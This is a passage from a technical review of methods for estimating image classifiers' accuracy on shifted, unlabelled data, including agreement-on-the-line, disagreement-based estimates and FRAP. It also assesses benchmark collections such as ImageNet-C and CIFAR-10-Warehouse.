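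Deng and Zheng state this assumption. They expect the method to work where image transformations can approximate the real variation, and to fail on target sets with very unusual patterns. If the target contained entirely different classes, the regression would still return an accuracy estimate, but it would be wrong. They suggest including such cases among the sample sets, or using out-of-distribution detection to reject them.

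Garg and colleagues object that the relation between a score and accuracy can change with the kind of shift. They add that even if the relation were stable for some score, a developer would need to know the kind of shift to build suitable sample sets, and developers often can't know this before deployment.

Their evidence for the first objection comes from the BREEDS tasks. In a plot of DoC's estimates against true accuracy, the sets with familiar subtypes and the sets with new subtypes lay around clearly different lines. A regression fitted on the familiar subtypes therefore left large errors on the new ones. Besides the LIVING-17 result, Garg and colleagues report three more tasks, with these mean absolute errors in points:

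| New subtypes in | DoC | DoC with regression | ATC, no regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| NONLIVING-26 | 29.9 | 18.1 | 19.4 |
| ENTITY-13 | 22.2 | 8.6 | 8.0 |
| ENTITY-30 | 24.7 | 12.3 | 10.2 |

This result is mixed, though Garg and colleagues present it as a failure of the regression approach. The regression removed between two fifths and three fifths of DoC's error and did slightly better than ATC on NONLIVING-26. But it generally did no better than ATC, which needs only source validation data, while the regression used dozens of labelled sets. The experiment shows that a line may not carry over from familiar subtypes to new ones. It does not test whether a line carries over from corrupted to natural images, because the sets used for fitting already included natural shifts as well as corruptions. It also tests a regression on DoC, not on the Fréchet distance.

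Deng, Zheng and colleagues partly address this in their 2025 study. They concede that the link between accuracy and the distance from source to target is often inconsistent, and they favour the nuclear norm instead. They fit a line on corrupted images and plot natural target sets against it: three re-collected versions of ImageNet, sketches, artistic renditions, and ObjectNet, which contains photographs of everyday objects in controlled but unusual settings. With the nuclear norm, these sets lie close to the line, while ATC and DoC stray from it on the sketches and ObjectNet. The same held for three natural variants of CIFAR-10 and for paintings of birds.

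These plots are direct evidence that a line fitted on corruptions can also fit some natural shifts, including changes of style. But they cover only about ten natural sets, and the study doesn't report an average error in percentage points for those sets. None of them isolates new subtypes, where Garg and colleagues found different lines. For new subtypes, the best evidence for using the spread of predictions comes from COTT, which needs no fitted line. Its errors were 5.9 points on ENTITY-30 and 10.5 on NONLIVING-26, in tests where the class frequencies stayed nearly the same.

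## Estimates from agreement between models

DIS² trains a second network to disagree with the classifier, and most of the other estimates use only the classifier's own outputs. Another approach is to run an ordinary second classifier on the same unlabelled images and count how often the two predict the same class. This share, called agreement, would equal the first classifier's accuracy if the second were always right. Since the second classifier also makes mistakes, the two differ by

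agreement − accuracy = P(both predict the same wrong class) − P(first right, second wrong)

Suppose two classifiers agree on 85% of the supplier's 8,000 photographs. If both make the same mistake on 8% of the photographs, and only the first is right on another 3%, the first classifier's accuracy is 85% − 8% + 3% = 80%. Agreement is a good estimate of its accuracy if the last two shares are both small or about equal.

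### When disagreement equals error

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained the same network twice on the same labelled images, changing only the random starting weights or the order of the images. Two networks that each get 20% of images wrong could disagree on between 0% of them, if they make identical mistakes, and 40%, if they are never wrong on the same image. On held-out images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, the disagreement rate was close to the error rate, which was typically 1 to 1.3 times as large. Nakkiran and Bansal had found a similar match in 2020, but they trained the two networks on separate sets of labelled images, which requires twice as much labelling.

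Jiang and colleagues call this match the generalisation disagreement equality:

E[disagreement between two runs] = E[error of one run]

where E averages over all the networks that the training procedure could produce. They prove that it holds if those networks are calibrated as a group. For each image, let *s*ₖ be the share of training runs that predict class *k*. Calibration requires, for every class and every share *q*,

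P(*Y* = *k* | *s*ₖ = *q*) = *q*

For example, suppose 90% of runs predict "cat" and 10% predict "dog" for each image in a group. Two random runs disagree on such an image with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. If the runs are calibrated, 90% of these images show cats and 10% show dogs. A random run is wrong about a cat 10% of the time and about a dog 90% of the time, so its expected error is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, which is also 18%. The same reasoning applies at every level of *q*, so the equality holds for the whole set.

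A shift can break the equality by changing the correct labels in such a group without changing the predictions. Suppose only 60% of the target images with a 90% vote for "cat" show cats. The runs still disagree 18% of the time, but the expected error is now 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 42%. The accuracy estimated from agreement is 82%, while the true accuracy is 58%.

The proof also works under a weaker condition, in which calibration only has to hold on average over the classes. If it does not hold exactly, the class-aggregated calibration error (CACE) limits the damage. CACE compares each share *q* with the actual frequency of the class, and adds up the gaps over all classes and values of *q*:

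|E[disagreement] − E[error]| ≤ CACE

*A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) restates both results for Bayesian models, which have a probability distribution over their parameters.

The bound is loose. In the cat example, CACE is 0.6 because "cat" and "dog" each have a gap of 30 points, but disagreement and error differ by only 24 points. Jiang and colleagues measured CACE on 100 networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. With different starting weights, the average error was 33.7% and the average disagreement 30.7%, a difference of 3.0 points, while CACE was 0.098. When the networks also had different training images, the difference fell to 1.2 points and CACE to 0.044. A developer needs labels to compute CACE on a target set, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that labelling the data to check calibration would defeat the purpose of estimating error without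 labels.

They also tried the method on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches that share seven classes. They trained pairs of networks on one style and tested them on all four. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, the equality held approximately for all but three combinations of training and test style. It failed for networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and for networks trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

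In Garg and colleagues' tests, estimates based on agreement between two networks were similarly uneven, with much larger errors on other digit collections and new subtypes than on new photographs.

### Accuracy and agreement on the same line

Agreement can be useful even when it does not equal accuracy, because of a pattern across many models. In 2021, Miller and colleagues plotted the source accuracy of many classifiers against their accuracy on one target set. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the points often lay almost exactly on a straight line, a pattern that Miller and colleagues called accuracy-on-the-line. This pattern held for newly collected versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for some corruptions, and for satellite images from later years and other regions.

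The line is straighter if both accuracies are on the probit scale. The probit of a share *p*, written Φ⁻¹(*p*), is the value that a standard bell-curve variable stays below with probability *p*. The probits of 50%, 84.1% and 97.7% are 0, 1 and 2. The scale stretches differences near 100%, where a gain of one point removes a large part of the remaining errors. On this scale, the line is

Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = *a* × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + *b*

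with one slope *a* and one intercept *b* for all the models on a given target set. Mania and Sra analyse the pattern under the assumption that a weaker model is rarely right about an image that a stronger model gets wrong.

If the line holds, the classifier with the highest source accuracy is also likely to have the highest target accuracy. But finding *a* and *b* this way requires labels, because it uses the true target accuracy of several models.

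Baek and colleagues measured how often pairs of neural networks agree on source images and on target images, and plotted one rate against the other. When the networks' source and target accuracies followed a line, the agreement rates did too, with almost the same slope and intercept. They call this agreement-on-the-line. Unlike the generalisation disagreement equality, it does not require agreement to equal accuracy, and it covers pairs with different architectures.

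Their simpler algorithm, ALine-S, has four steps:

1. Collect at least three neural networks trained on the source data.
2. Measure the agreement of every pair on source validation images and on the unlabelled target images.
3. Convert the agreements to probits and fit a line that predicts target agreement from source agreement.
4. Convert each network's source accuracy to a probit, apply the line, and convert the result back to a percentage.

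Suppose networks A, B and C give these agreements:

| Pair | Agreement on source | Agreement on target | Source probit | Target probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 94% | 82.7% | 1.555 | 0.944 |
| B and C | 92% | 79.5% | 1.405 | 0.824 |
| A and C | 90% | 76.6% | 1.282 | 0.725 |

The fitted line has a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −0.3. If A has a source accuracy of 95%, its source probit is 1.645. Its predicted target probit is then 0.8 × 1.645 − 0.3 = 1.016, which corresponds to a target accuracy of about 84.5%. For a network with 80% source accuracy, the same line predicts about 65%, a larger fall in percentage points.

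ALine-S uses A's agreement with other networks only to fit the line. If A disagrees with the others on the target more than the line predicts, that is a sign that it may be doing worse than its source accuracy suggests. The second algorithm, ALine-D, takes this into account. For every pair *i* and *j*, it sets up the equation

½(*u*ᵢ + *u*ⱼ) = Φ⁻¹(target agreement) + *a* × [ ½(*v*ᵢ + *v*ⱼ) − Φ⁻¹(source agreement) ]

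where *v* is the probit of a network's source accuracy and *u* is the unknown probit of its target accuracy. Least squares then finds the values of *u* that fit all the equations best.

If every pair lies exactly on the line, ALine-D gives the same estimates as ALine-S. Suppose instead that the target probits of A's two pairs are each 0.05 below the line, and the B and C pair's is 0.10 above it. Solving the three equations then lowers A's estimated probit by 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.20, from 1.016 to 0.816. A's estimated accuracy falls from 84.5% to about 79%.

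### Where the lines hold and fail

Baek and colleagues tested 50 pretrained networks on a new version of ImageNet and at least 150 networks on each of their other main shifts. The table gives the slope, intercept and R² of each line.

| Target set | Accuracy line | R² | Agreement line | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1, new photographs | 0.842, −0.216 | 0.999 | 0.857, −0.205 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10.2, new photographs | 0.768, −0.287 | 0.999 | 0.839, −0.226 | 0.996 |
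| ImageNetV2, new photographs | 0.946, −0.309 | 0.997 | 0.972, −0.274 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.834, −0.228 | 0.995 | 0.870, −0.239 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, later years and other regions | 0.952, −0.163 | 0.998 | 0.954, −0.121 | 0.995 |
| Wildlife photographs, other cameras | 0.700, −0.037 | 0.738 | 0.411, −0.094 | 0.424 |
| Tissue slides, another hospital | 0.373, 0.046 | 0.263 | 0.381, 0.075 | 0.226 |

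Both lines fit almost perfectly on the first five sets, but neither does on the wildlife photographs or tissue slides. The two lines for tissue slides are nearly identical, but they are of little use because networks with the same source accuracy had very different target accuracies.

A developer can measure the R² of the agreement line without labels, and a low value is a sign that the estimates may be unreliable. Methods based on confidence, feature distances or the nuclear norm have no comparable test. Baek and colleagues recommend checking the agreement line before relying on the estimates or choosing a network by its source accuracy.

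Passing the check does not guarantee a good estimate. On CIFAR-10.2, the agreements follow a line with an R² of 0.996, but its slope is significantly higher than that of the accuracy line. For a network with 95% source accuracy, the accuracy line gives 83.6% and the agreement line gives 87.6%. The estimate is therefore four points too high, and this error cannot be detected from the agreements.

The error could be much larger if the labelling rule changes, as with the two clinics that grade retinas differently. Each network's accuracy depends on which clinic's grades count as correct, but the agreement between networks does not, so the agreement line would be identical for both clinics and cannot match both sets of accuracies. Baek and colleagues observed agreement-on-the-line on many datasets, but they explicitly do not claim that it is universal. They also cite later work that found curved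 and even negative relations between source and target accuracy. When the relation is negative, choosing the network with the highest source accuracy is the wrong strategy.

The matching slopes also seem specific to neural networks. On the foggy CIFAR-10 images, random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers and several other model types had accuracies on the same line as the neural networks, but their agreements followed different lines. A developer therefore cannot enlarge a small collection of networks by adding simpler models that are quick to train.

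The next table compares the two algorithms with ATC and with plain agreement, which estimates accuracy as the share of matching predictions. The figures are mean absolute errors in percentage points, averaged over the networks.

| Target set | ALine-S | ALine-D | ATC | Plain agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| ImageNetV2 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
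| CIFAR-10 with snow | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Satellite images | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| Cell images, other batches | 0.5 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 8.7 |
| Wildlife photographs | 6.0 | 5.0 | 12.1 | 7.4 |
| Tissue slides | 8.3 | 5.5 | 11.9 | 6.8 |

Using the line instead of plain agreement clearly improved the estimates on most sets. Where the lines held, the advantage over ATC was small except on cell images, and ATC was better on ImageNetV2. ATC did worse on networks with low target accuracy, while ALine-D did as well on those as on other networks. CIFAR-10.2 is a clear exception to Baek and colleagues' claim that their error is at most two points wherever the lines hold. They also report that ALine-D beats earlier methods where the lines fail. That is true for tissue slides, but on the wildlife photographs average confidence had a slightly lower error (4.5 points against 5.0).

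The many networks needed can come from a single training run. Baek and colleagues saved a copy of one network every five passes through the CIFAR-10 training data and used these copies as the collection. ALine-D's average error on CIFAR-10.1 was then 2.2 points, twice as high as with independently trained networks but still low. On ImageNetV2, the same approach gave an error of 3.6 points.

### One classifier on many target sets

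ALine was designed for many networks on one target set, but a developer with a deployed classifier often has one network and many target sets. Baek and colleagues briefly tested this second case. To estimate one network's accuracy on every corruption and strength in the corrupted CIFAR-10 collection, they combined it with 29 pretrained networks and used ALine-D. The estimates ranked the corrupted sets almost perfectly (ρ = 0.995).

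Sun and colleagues adapted the method to the 180 target sets of CIFAR-10-Warehouse as MS-AoL, for "multiple sets agreement-on-the-line". They trained 70 networks on CIFAR-10 and repeated the agreement procedure for each target set, so each set can have its own slope and intercept. From each run they kept the value for the network under evaluation, which gave one score per set.

Seventy networks form 70 × 69 / 2 = 2,415 pairs, so all 180 sets require 434,700 comparisons. Comparing two stored lists of predictions takes little compute, so most of the compute goes to training the networks and running all of them on every new image. The 180 sets contain 608,691 images, so the seventy networks must make 42.6 million predictions, while a method that uses only the classifier needs 0.6 million. MS-AoL had the lowest average error of the methods in the benchmark, but Sun and colleagues call its computational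 burden significant.

In that benchmark, MS-AoL also loses one of ALine's advantages, the ability to estimate accuracy as a percentage without target labels. Sun and colleagues put ALine's output through the same label-based fitted line as every other method, so their results show how well the MS-AoL score tracks accuracy across sets, not how accurate ALine's label-free percentages would have been.

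### Agreement of a classifier with itself

Neighbourhood invariance needs no second network. It measures whether a classifier keeps its prediction when small changes are made to an image that should not affect the label, such as a slight crop or a change of brightness. The procedure is as follows:

1. Make several altered copies of each target image.
2. Run the classifier on the copies and find the class it predicts most often.
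3. Record the share of copies with that prediction.
4. Average these shares over the target set.

If the classifier labels eight of ten copies "dog" and two "wolf", the image scores 0.8. A low average score suggests that many images lie close to a boundary between classes, where mistakes are more likely. Turning the average into an accuracy percentage requires a fitted line, as with the nuclear norm. Using ten copies per image requires ten times as many predictions, which is still far fewer than MS-AoL needs.

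The score doesn't detect mistakes that the classifier repeats on altered copies of an image. A classifier that labels CelebA's blond men "not blond" will probably give a slightly cropped portrait the same label, so the image will score close to 1. The alterations must also leave the correct label unchanged, as a half turn does for a satellite photograph but not for a 6, which becomes a 9. If the classifier was trained on images altered in the same way, its predictions may be stable without being right.

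### Training a better second classifier

The networks in ALine make many of the same mistakes as the classifier, and the fitted line has to correct for them. Chuang and colleagues instead compared the classifier with networks trained to have similar features on source and target images, and treated the predictions of those networks as stand-ins for the missing labels. In 2021, Chen, Liu and colleagues extended this idea with self-training ensembles, which learn from the target images on which they disagree with the classifier. The method works roughly like this:

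1. Train an ensemble of networks, using the labelled source images and the unlabelled target images.
2. For each target image, take the class that most of the ensemble predicts.
3. Where this differs from the classifier's prediction, mark the image as a probable mistake and use the ensemble's class as its provisional label.
4. Train the ensemble again with these provisional labels added, and repeat.
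5. Take the final agreement between the ensemble and the classifier as the estimated accuracy.

Step 4 is meant to find mistakes that the ensemble shares with the classifier. Suppose the classifier labels 100 cartoon wolves "dog". At first, the ensemble may label 30 of them "wolf" and the other 70 "dog", so agreement counts 70 mistakes as correct predictions. After training on those 30 as wolves, the ensemble may recognise most of the others. The ensemble is meant to predict the correct labels, unlike the critic in DIS².

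Self-training can also amplify the ensemble's errors. If the classifier was right about the 30 images and the ensemble wrong, training on the wrong labels may spread the mistake to similar images and make the accuracy estimate too low. The method also requires training several networks for each target set, whereas ALine can reuse the same networks, and temperature scaling and ATC can be fitted once on source data and then applied to every new set.

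### A foundation model as the reference

A foundation model is trained on far broader data than the classifier, so it might share fewer of the classifier's mistakes. Fused Reference Alignment Prediction (FRAP) uses such a model to check the classifier. In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested FRAP with CLIP and SigLIP, which are trained on images and their captions. These models can classify an image without further training by measuring how similar it is to the name of each class.

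Raw similarities differ very little between classes. If an image has a similarity of 0.30 to one class and 0.22 to each of nine others, softmax gives the top class a probability of only 0.107. Dividing the similarities by a temperature τ of 0.05 raises that probability to 0.355, and τ = 0.01 raises it to 0.997. FRAP therefore has to choose a temperature before it can combine the two models:

1. Choose the τ that brings the foundation model's probabilities on the target images as close as possible to the classifier's, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence.
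2. For each image, average the two sets of probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident model. If the classifier's confidence is *c* and the foundation model's is *r*, the classifier's weight is *c* / (*c* + *r*).
3. Multiply the classifier's probability for each class by the combined probability for that class, and add up the products to get the image's score.
4. Set a threshold and estimate accuracy as in ATC, using these scores instead of confidences.

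For example, suppose a classifier gives an image probabilities of 0.8 for "dog" and 0.2 for "wolf". If the foundation model gives 0.7 for "dog", the combined probability of "dog" is 0.753 and the score is 0.652. If it gives 0.7 for "wolf" instead, the combined probability of "dog" is 0.567 and the score is 0.540. With a threshold of 0.6, FRAP counts the prediction as correct in the first case and wrong in the second. ATC would treat both cases the same way, because the classifier's confidence is 0.8 in both.

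Li, Zhao and colleagues compared FRAP with nine other methods on 18 groups of target sets. The table shows some of the mean absolute errors, in points. One column shows the errors with random numbers in place of CLIP's outputs, and the last shows the errors from treating CLIP's predictions as the correct labels.

| Target sets | ATC | COTT | FRAP with CLIP | FRAP with random reference | CLIP's labels alone |
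|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, new photographs | 12.0 | 12.0 | 2.1 | 11.1 | 5.0 |
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 14.1 | 9.6 | 3.2 | 12.6 | 10.5 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 2.5 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 9.3 |
| ImageNet, corruptions | 2.6 | 2.1 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 7.1 |
| Satellite images | 2.6 | 8.8 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 40.9 |
| LIVING-17, new subtypes | 11.1 | 7.8 | 5.4 | 10.2 | 1.8 |
| NONLIVING-26, new subtypes | 9.7 | 5.8 | 6.7 | 9.0 | 0.9 |
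| Average of all 18 groups | 8.5 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 8.1 | 10.3 |

FRAP with CLIP had the lowest average error, but it beat COTT by only 0.2 points and was best on six of the 18 groups. Its lead came entirely from the four CIFAR groups. On the other 14, COTT's average error was 5.2 points and FRAP's was 6.9.

The CIFAR results may overstate FRAP's advantage. One of the four groups is listed as a natural shift of CIFAR-100 but is the collection's ordinary test set. ATC should do well there because its threshold comes from data with the same distribution, yet its reported error is more than 12 points. ATC's error on new CIFAR-10 photographs is also 12.0 points, compared with 4.4 in the tests by Baek and colleagues. Li, Zhao and colleagues included networks saved at different stages of training, which may explain part of this difference. But that does not explain ATC's large error without any shift,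 so the validation data may not have been comparable with the test data.

How much CLIP helps varies greatly between tasks. It helped most on CIFAR and on new subtypes, which are absent from the classifier's training data but probably not from CLIP's. On all four tasks with new subtypes, taking CLIP's predictions as labels gave a lower error than FRAP did, so combining those predictions with the classifier's outputs made the estimates worse. On satellite images, CLIP's labels alone were almost useless, but they hurt FRAP's estimates less because FRAP also uses the classifier's outputs.

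The random reference gave a lower error than CLIP on 10 of the 18 groups, including all those based on ImageNet and Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version with 200 classes. Its average error was only modestly higher, which Li, Zhao and colleagues present as evidence of robustness. This result also shows that much of FRAP's performance comes from the classifier's own probabilities and the threshold. Removing the threshold raised the average error with CLIP from 6.5 to 10.0 points.

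SigLIP with its original fixed scale had the lowest average error in the study, at 5.7 points. Learning the temperature from the target set, as FRAP normally does, raised SigLIP's error to 7.3. With CLIP, the learned temperature gave a slightly lower error than a fixed one (6.5 against 6.6). A developer without target labels cannot tell which model and temperature will work best, and Li, Zhao and colleagues leave open how to choose the reference model.

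## How the test collections are built

A developer cannot tell from unlabelled images which of these methods will work on them, so the developer has to choose based on past tests. Researchers run such tests on a testbed, which is a collection of labelled target sets. They run the methods without the labels and use the labels only for scoring.

For one fixed classifier, each target set gives only one predicted accuracy and one true accuracy to compare. Adding images to the set measures the true accuracy more precisely but doesn't add another comparison. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) calculate that if a classifier gets 90% of 2,000 images right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 88.6% to 91.3%. With 200,000 images the interval would be much narrower, but a method that predicted 90% might still have been right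 by chance.

Testing on several sets makes it less likely that a method does well by luck. A score unrelated to accuracy has a one in six chance of putting three target sets in the right order, but only a one in 720 chance with six sets. Measuring a method's average error precisely also takes many sets. If the error has a standard deviation of 5 points across sets, the standard error of its average is 2.5 points with four sets and about 0.4 points with 180 independent ones. Many of the gaps between methods in the experiments described so far are smaller than 2.5 points.

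### Corrupted versions of the same photographs

The easiest way to get many labelled sets is to alter images that already have labels. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to the ImageNet validation images, each at five strengths, giving 75 sets of 50,000 images. The corruptions cover noise, blur, weather (such as snow, frost and fog) and digital effects (such as pixelation and JPEG compression). Four extra corruptions, one per category, bring the total to the 19 kinds and 95 sets that Garg and colleagues used. CIFAR-10-C applies the same corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test images.

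Hendrycks and Dietterich designed these sets to measure how well classifiers handle corrupted images, not to test accuracy predictors. They added some natural variation, such as a different fog pattern for each image. But every corrupted copy keeps its original label, so class frequencies stay the same. CIFAR-10's test set has 1,000 images of each class, and so does each corrupted version. Testing on these sets therefore cannot reveal the weakness of COT and the nuclear norm when class frequencies change.

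A more basic limit is that the corrupted sets reuse the same objects in the same poses. Sun and colleagues compare CIFAR-10-Warehouse with 188 corrupted sets, which contain 1.84 million images by the counts in their paper. All of these images come from 14,000 originals: 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 2,000 each from the re-collected sets CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2. If the originals include no paper models of horses, the corrupted sets don't include any either.

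Barz and Denzler, in *Do we train on test data?*, found that 3.3% of CIFAR-10's test images have duplicates in the training set. About 330 of the 10,000 images in each corrupted version of the test set are therefore altered copies of pictures that were effectively in the training data.

The strongest corruptions may also be too strong for a useful test. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that adjust a network's internal representation of an image, leaves out ImageNet-C's fifth and strongest corruption level because the damage often hides the object. When even a person could not name the object, almost any measure of image damage will correctly predict low accuracy. Including such sets can therefore make a crude predictor look better than it would on recognisable images.

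### Re-collected photographs

Another option is to repeat the process that produced the original test images. CIFAR-10 came from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million 32×32-pixel pictures. Its creators gathered them by entering about 75,000 nouns into search engines. To build CIFAR-10.1, Recht and colleagues went back to Tiny Images and used the 25 most common keywords for each class, which kept the mix of subtypes close to the original. The most common keyword for aeroplanes, for example, is "stealth bomber", so a random selection of aeroplanes would have looked quite different.

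One researcher selected about 9,000 candidate images, and a second removed those that were unclear or did not meet the original labelling rules. They then sampled about 2,000 images in the original keyword proportions and removed near-duplicates of CIFAR-10 images. They used no classifier to select images, so the selection could not favour any particular network.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) followed a similar procedure for ImageNetV2. The researchers took photographs from Flickr, uploaded around the same time as ImageNet's, and paid online workers to check the labels. Although they copied the original process closely, classifiers lost 11 to 14 points of accuracy on the new images. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, the accuracies almost exactly matched the original ones. The true accuracy on a natural test set thus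 depends partly on how strictly people clean it.

Re-collected sets contain new photographs, but few such sets exist because each takes a lot of manual work. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 together give two pairs of numbers per classifier, and ImageNetV2 comes in three versions of 10,000 images. These sets also cover only mild shifts, because they were meant to stay as close to the original data as possible. Building more sets the way CIFAR-10.1 was built has become harder because Tiny Images has been withdrawn over sensitive content, according to the UC Irvine ML Repository's *CIFAR-10* page.

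### Collections with several domains

Researchers who study how classifiers generalise have also built collections with larger natural shifts. PACS has four domains, each a different style of picture. DomainNet has 345 classes and 586,575 images, almost as many images as CIFAR-10-Warehouse, but its six domains can supply at most six pairs for one classifier.

In practice the number of target sets is often smaller, because some of the domains supply the training data. Yu and colleagues train each PACS classifier on three domains and test it on the fourth, so each classifier has only one target set. That is enough to rank many classifiers on the same set, but not to test whether a score tracks one classifier's accuracy across different sets.

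iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs, seems to solve the problem of numbers because it has 323 domains, one per camera. However, no single camera captures every species. The collection's original purpose was counting animals, so many images also show several at once. Sun and colleagues note that researchers usually merge the cameras into a few large groups, sometimes only two, so that each group covers all the classes.

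If the cameras were kept separate, it would be hard to tell what caused an error in COT's estimate. For a camera that photographs only deer and foxes, the error could come from the missing classes or from the camera's lighting and background.

### The 180 sets of CIFAR-10-Warehouse

Sun and colleagues built CIFAR-10-Warehouse to combine many domains with newly collected images and a complete set of classes. It contains 608,691 images in 180 sets, each with all ten CIFAR-10 classes: aeroplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. They collected 143 of the sets by searching the web and generated the other 37.

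For each searched set, they entered the ten class names into one search engine or image site and selected one of its colour options. The results for "yellow" on Google, for example, form one set and the results for "yellow" on Bing form another. On four of the engines they repeated the searches with the word "cartoon" added. The supplement by Sun and colleagues lists the number of colour options for each source:

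| Source | Sets from keyword searches | Sets from cartoon searches |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 12 | 12 |
| Bing | 12 | 12 |
| Baidu | 12 | 12 |
| 360 | 12 | 12 |
| Sogou | 12 | – |
| Flickr | 15 | – |
| Pexels | 20 | – |
| Total | 95 | 48 |

Google, Bing and the Chinese engines Baidu, 360 and Sogou are general search engines. Flickr is a photo-sharing site and Pexels offers stock photographs.

The remaining 37 sets come from Stable Diffusion 2.1, a model that generates images from text prompts. Twelve sets use the prompt "High quality photo of" followed by a colour and a class name, and another twelve ask for a cartoon picture in the same way. The other 13 use prompts without colours, chosen to put objects in unusual settings, materials or styles:

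- Four change the setting or surface: in a cage, on a table, painted on a box or painted on a T-shirt.
- Six ask for models: origami, Lego, wooden, toy, 3D or sculpture.
- The last three ask for a sketch, an oil painting or a messy background.

Since each prompt applies to all ten classes, one set contains caged ships and trucks as well as caged birds.

Sun and colleagues removed unsuitable images from every set by hand and kept a record of those with wrong labels. They also blurred human faces and licence plates. The ImageNetV2 experiment showed that such cleaning can affect accuracy. If the cleaners were stricter with cartoons than with photographs, for example, the cartoon sets would be easier than the raw search results, and part of the difference between the two groups would come from the cleaning.

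The sets contain between 300 and 8,000 images and average about 3,400. Bing's twelve cartoon sets average about 1,200 images, while Flickr's fifteen sets average about 4,800. Small sets limit how closely any method can predict accuracy. Suppose a classifier has an 80% chance of being right on images of a certain kind. On a set of 300 such images, its actual accuracy will differ from 80% by an average of 1.8 points by chance. A method that predicted exactly 80% every time would have an MAE of 1.8 points on such sets, compared with about 0.4 points on sets of 8,000.

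Class frequencies vary moderately in the searched sets, so the main collection tests the methods under some label shift as well as a change of appearance. This makes it harder than the corrupted sets for methods that rely on fixed class frequencies. But an error on one of its sets does not show which of the two changes caused it. For a separate experiment, Sun and colleagues tried to build a balanced version by sampling 100 images per class from every set, or all available images if a class had fewer.

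### How realistic the images are

Sun and colleagues describe most of their sets as "real-world". The searched sets are natural shifts, but they may not resemble the data a deployed classifier would receive.

Search engines return the pictures that best match a query, and these probably show the object more clearly than the average photograph does. A farm camera would record horses that are distant, half hidden or facing away, and few such pictures would rank highly in a search for "horse". CIFAR-10's images also came from search engines, by way of Tiny Images, so the source and most of the target sets share this bias. The Warehouse may therefore understate the shift from web pictures to those taken by an ordinary camera.

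The colour options create groups that would rarely occur in practice, such as a batch in which every image is mainly purple. Sun and colleagues also point out that searches for the same class with different colours return different content. A green filter might return more birds among leaves, for instance, while a yellow one might return more canaries and toy ducks. A fall in accuracy between two such sets could therefore come from the colour, the species or the background. Natural shifts typically mix causes in this way too, but as a result the name of a set does not identify the cause of an error.

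About a fifth of the sets consist entirely of generated images. Stable Diffusion creates new images instead of altering old ones, so the generated images are not corruptions, but they do not come from any place where a classifier might operate. They are useful for testing combinations that are hard to find by searching, such as a Lego deer. Sun and colleagues observe that generated images often show large, distinct objects, which also distinguishes them from everyday photographs. Without the generated and cartoon sets, the 95 keyword sets remain, just over half the collection.

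The main tests also shrink every image from the Warehouse's 224×224 pixels to 32×32, the size of the CIFAR-10 images used to train the classifiers. This leaves one pixel in 49 and may remove much of the texture that separates an oil painting from a photograph. Most deployed classifiers work with larger images, so results at 32×32 may not apply to them. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018), an early version of their work, reported that corruption tests on 32×32 images did not predict robustness on larger ones. That finding concerns the accuracy of classifiers, not the quality of accuracy predictions, but it is a reason for caution.

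Sun and colleagues defend the small size by arguing that, with ten easily distinguished classes, large images would make accuracy too easy to predict. They also ran a test at 224×224, in which the scores generally followed accuracy more closely. However, they used classifiers trained on CINIC-10 for that test, which Darlow, Crowley and colleagues built by adding shrunken ImageNet pictures to CIFAR-10 (*CINIC-10 is not ImageNet or CIFAR-10*, 2018). Because the training data changed along with the image size, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from larger images.

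### Whether 180 sets are 180 environments

The standard error of 0.4 points for 180 sets was calculated on the assumption that the sets were independent. The Warehouse's sets come from only eight sources, or fourteen groups if keyword searches, cartoon searches and the three kinds of prompt count separately. The twelve Google cartoon sets share a search engine, a query and probably many of the same websites. A method that overestimates accuracy on the red sets may well overestimate it on the blue ones too.

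A standard formula from survey sampling shows how much this could matter. If *n* sets fall into equal groups of *m*, and the errors of two sets in the same group have a correlation of *r*, the average error is about as precise as it would be with

effective number of sets = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

With 180 sets in fourteen groups, *m* is about 13. A correlation of 0.1 would make the 180 sets equivalent to 82 independent ones. A correlation of 0.3 would make them equivalent to about 40, and the standard error would be 0.8 points instead of the 0.4 expected if all 180 were independent. These correlations are illustrative, but even 40 independent sets would be far more than PACS or DomainNet has.

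Sun and colleagues present some evidence that the groups differ. They ranked the prediction methods by their errors within individual groups and compared the rankings. The correlation was 0.305 between the unusual prompts and the plain generated photographs, 0.438 between Google and Flickr, and 0.648 between the Bing and Baidu cartoons. A method that does well on one group may therefore do poorly on another. But these correlations are imprecise because they rank only about ten methods, and they don't compare different colours within a group.

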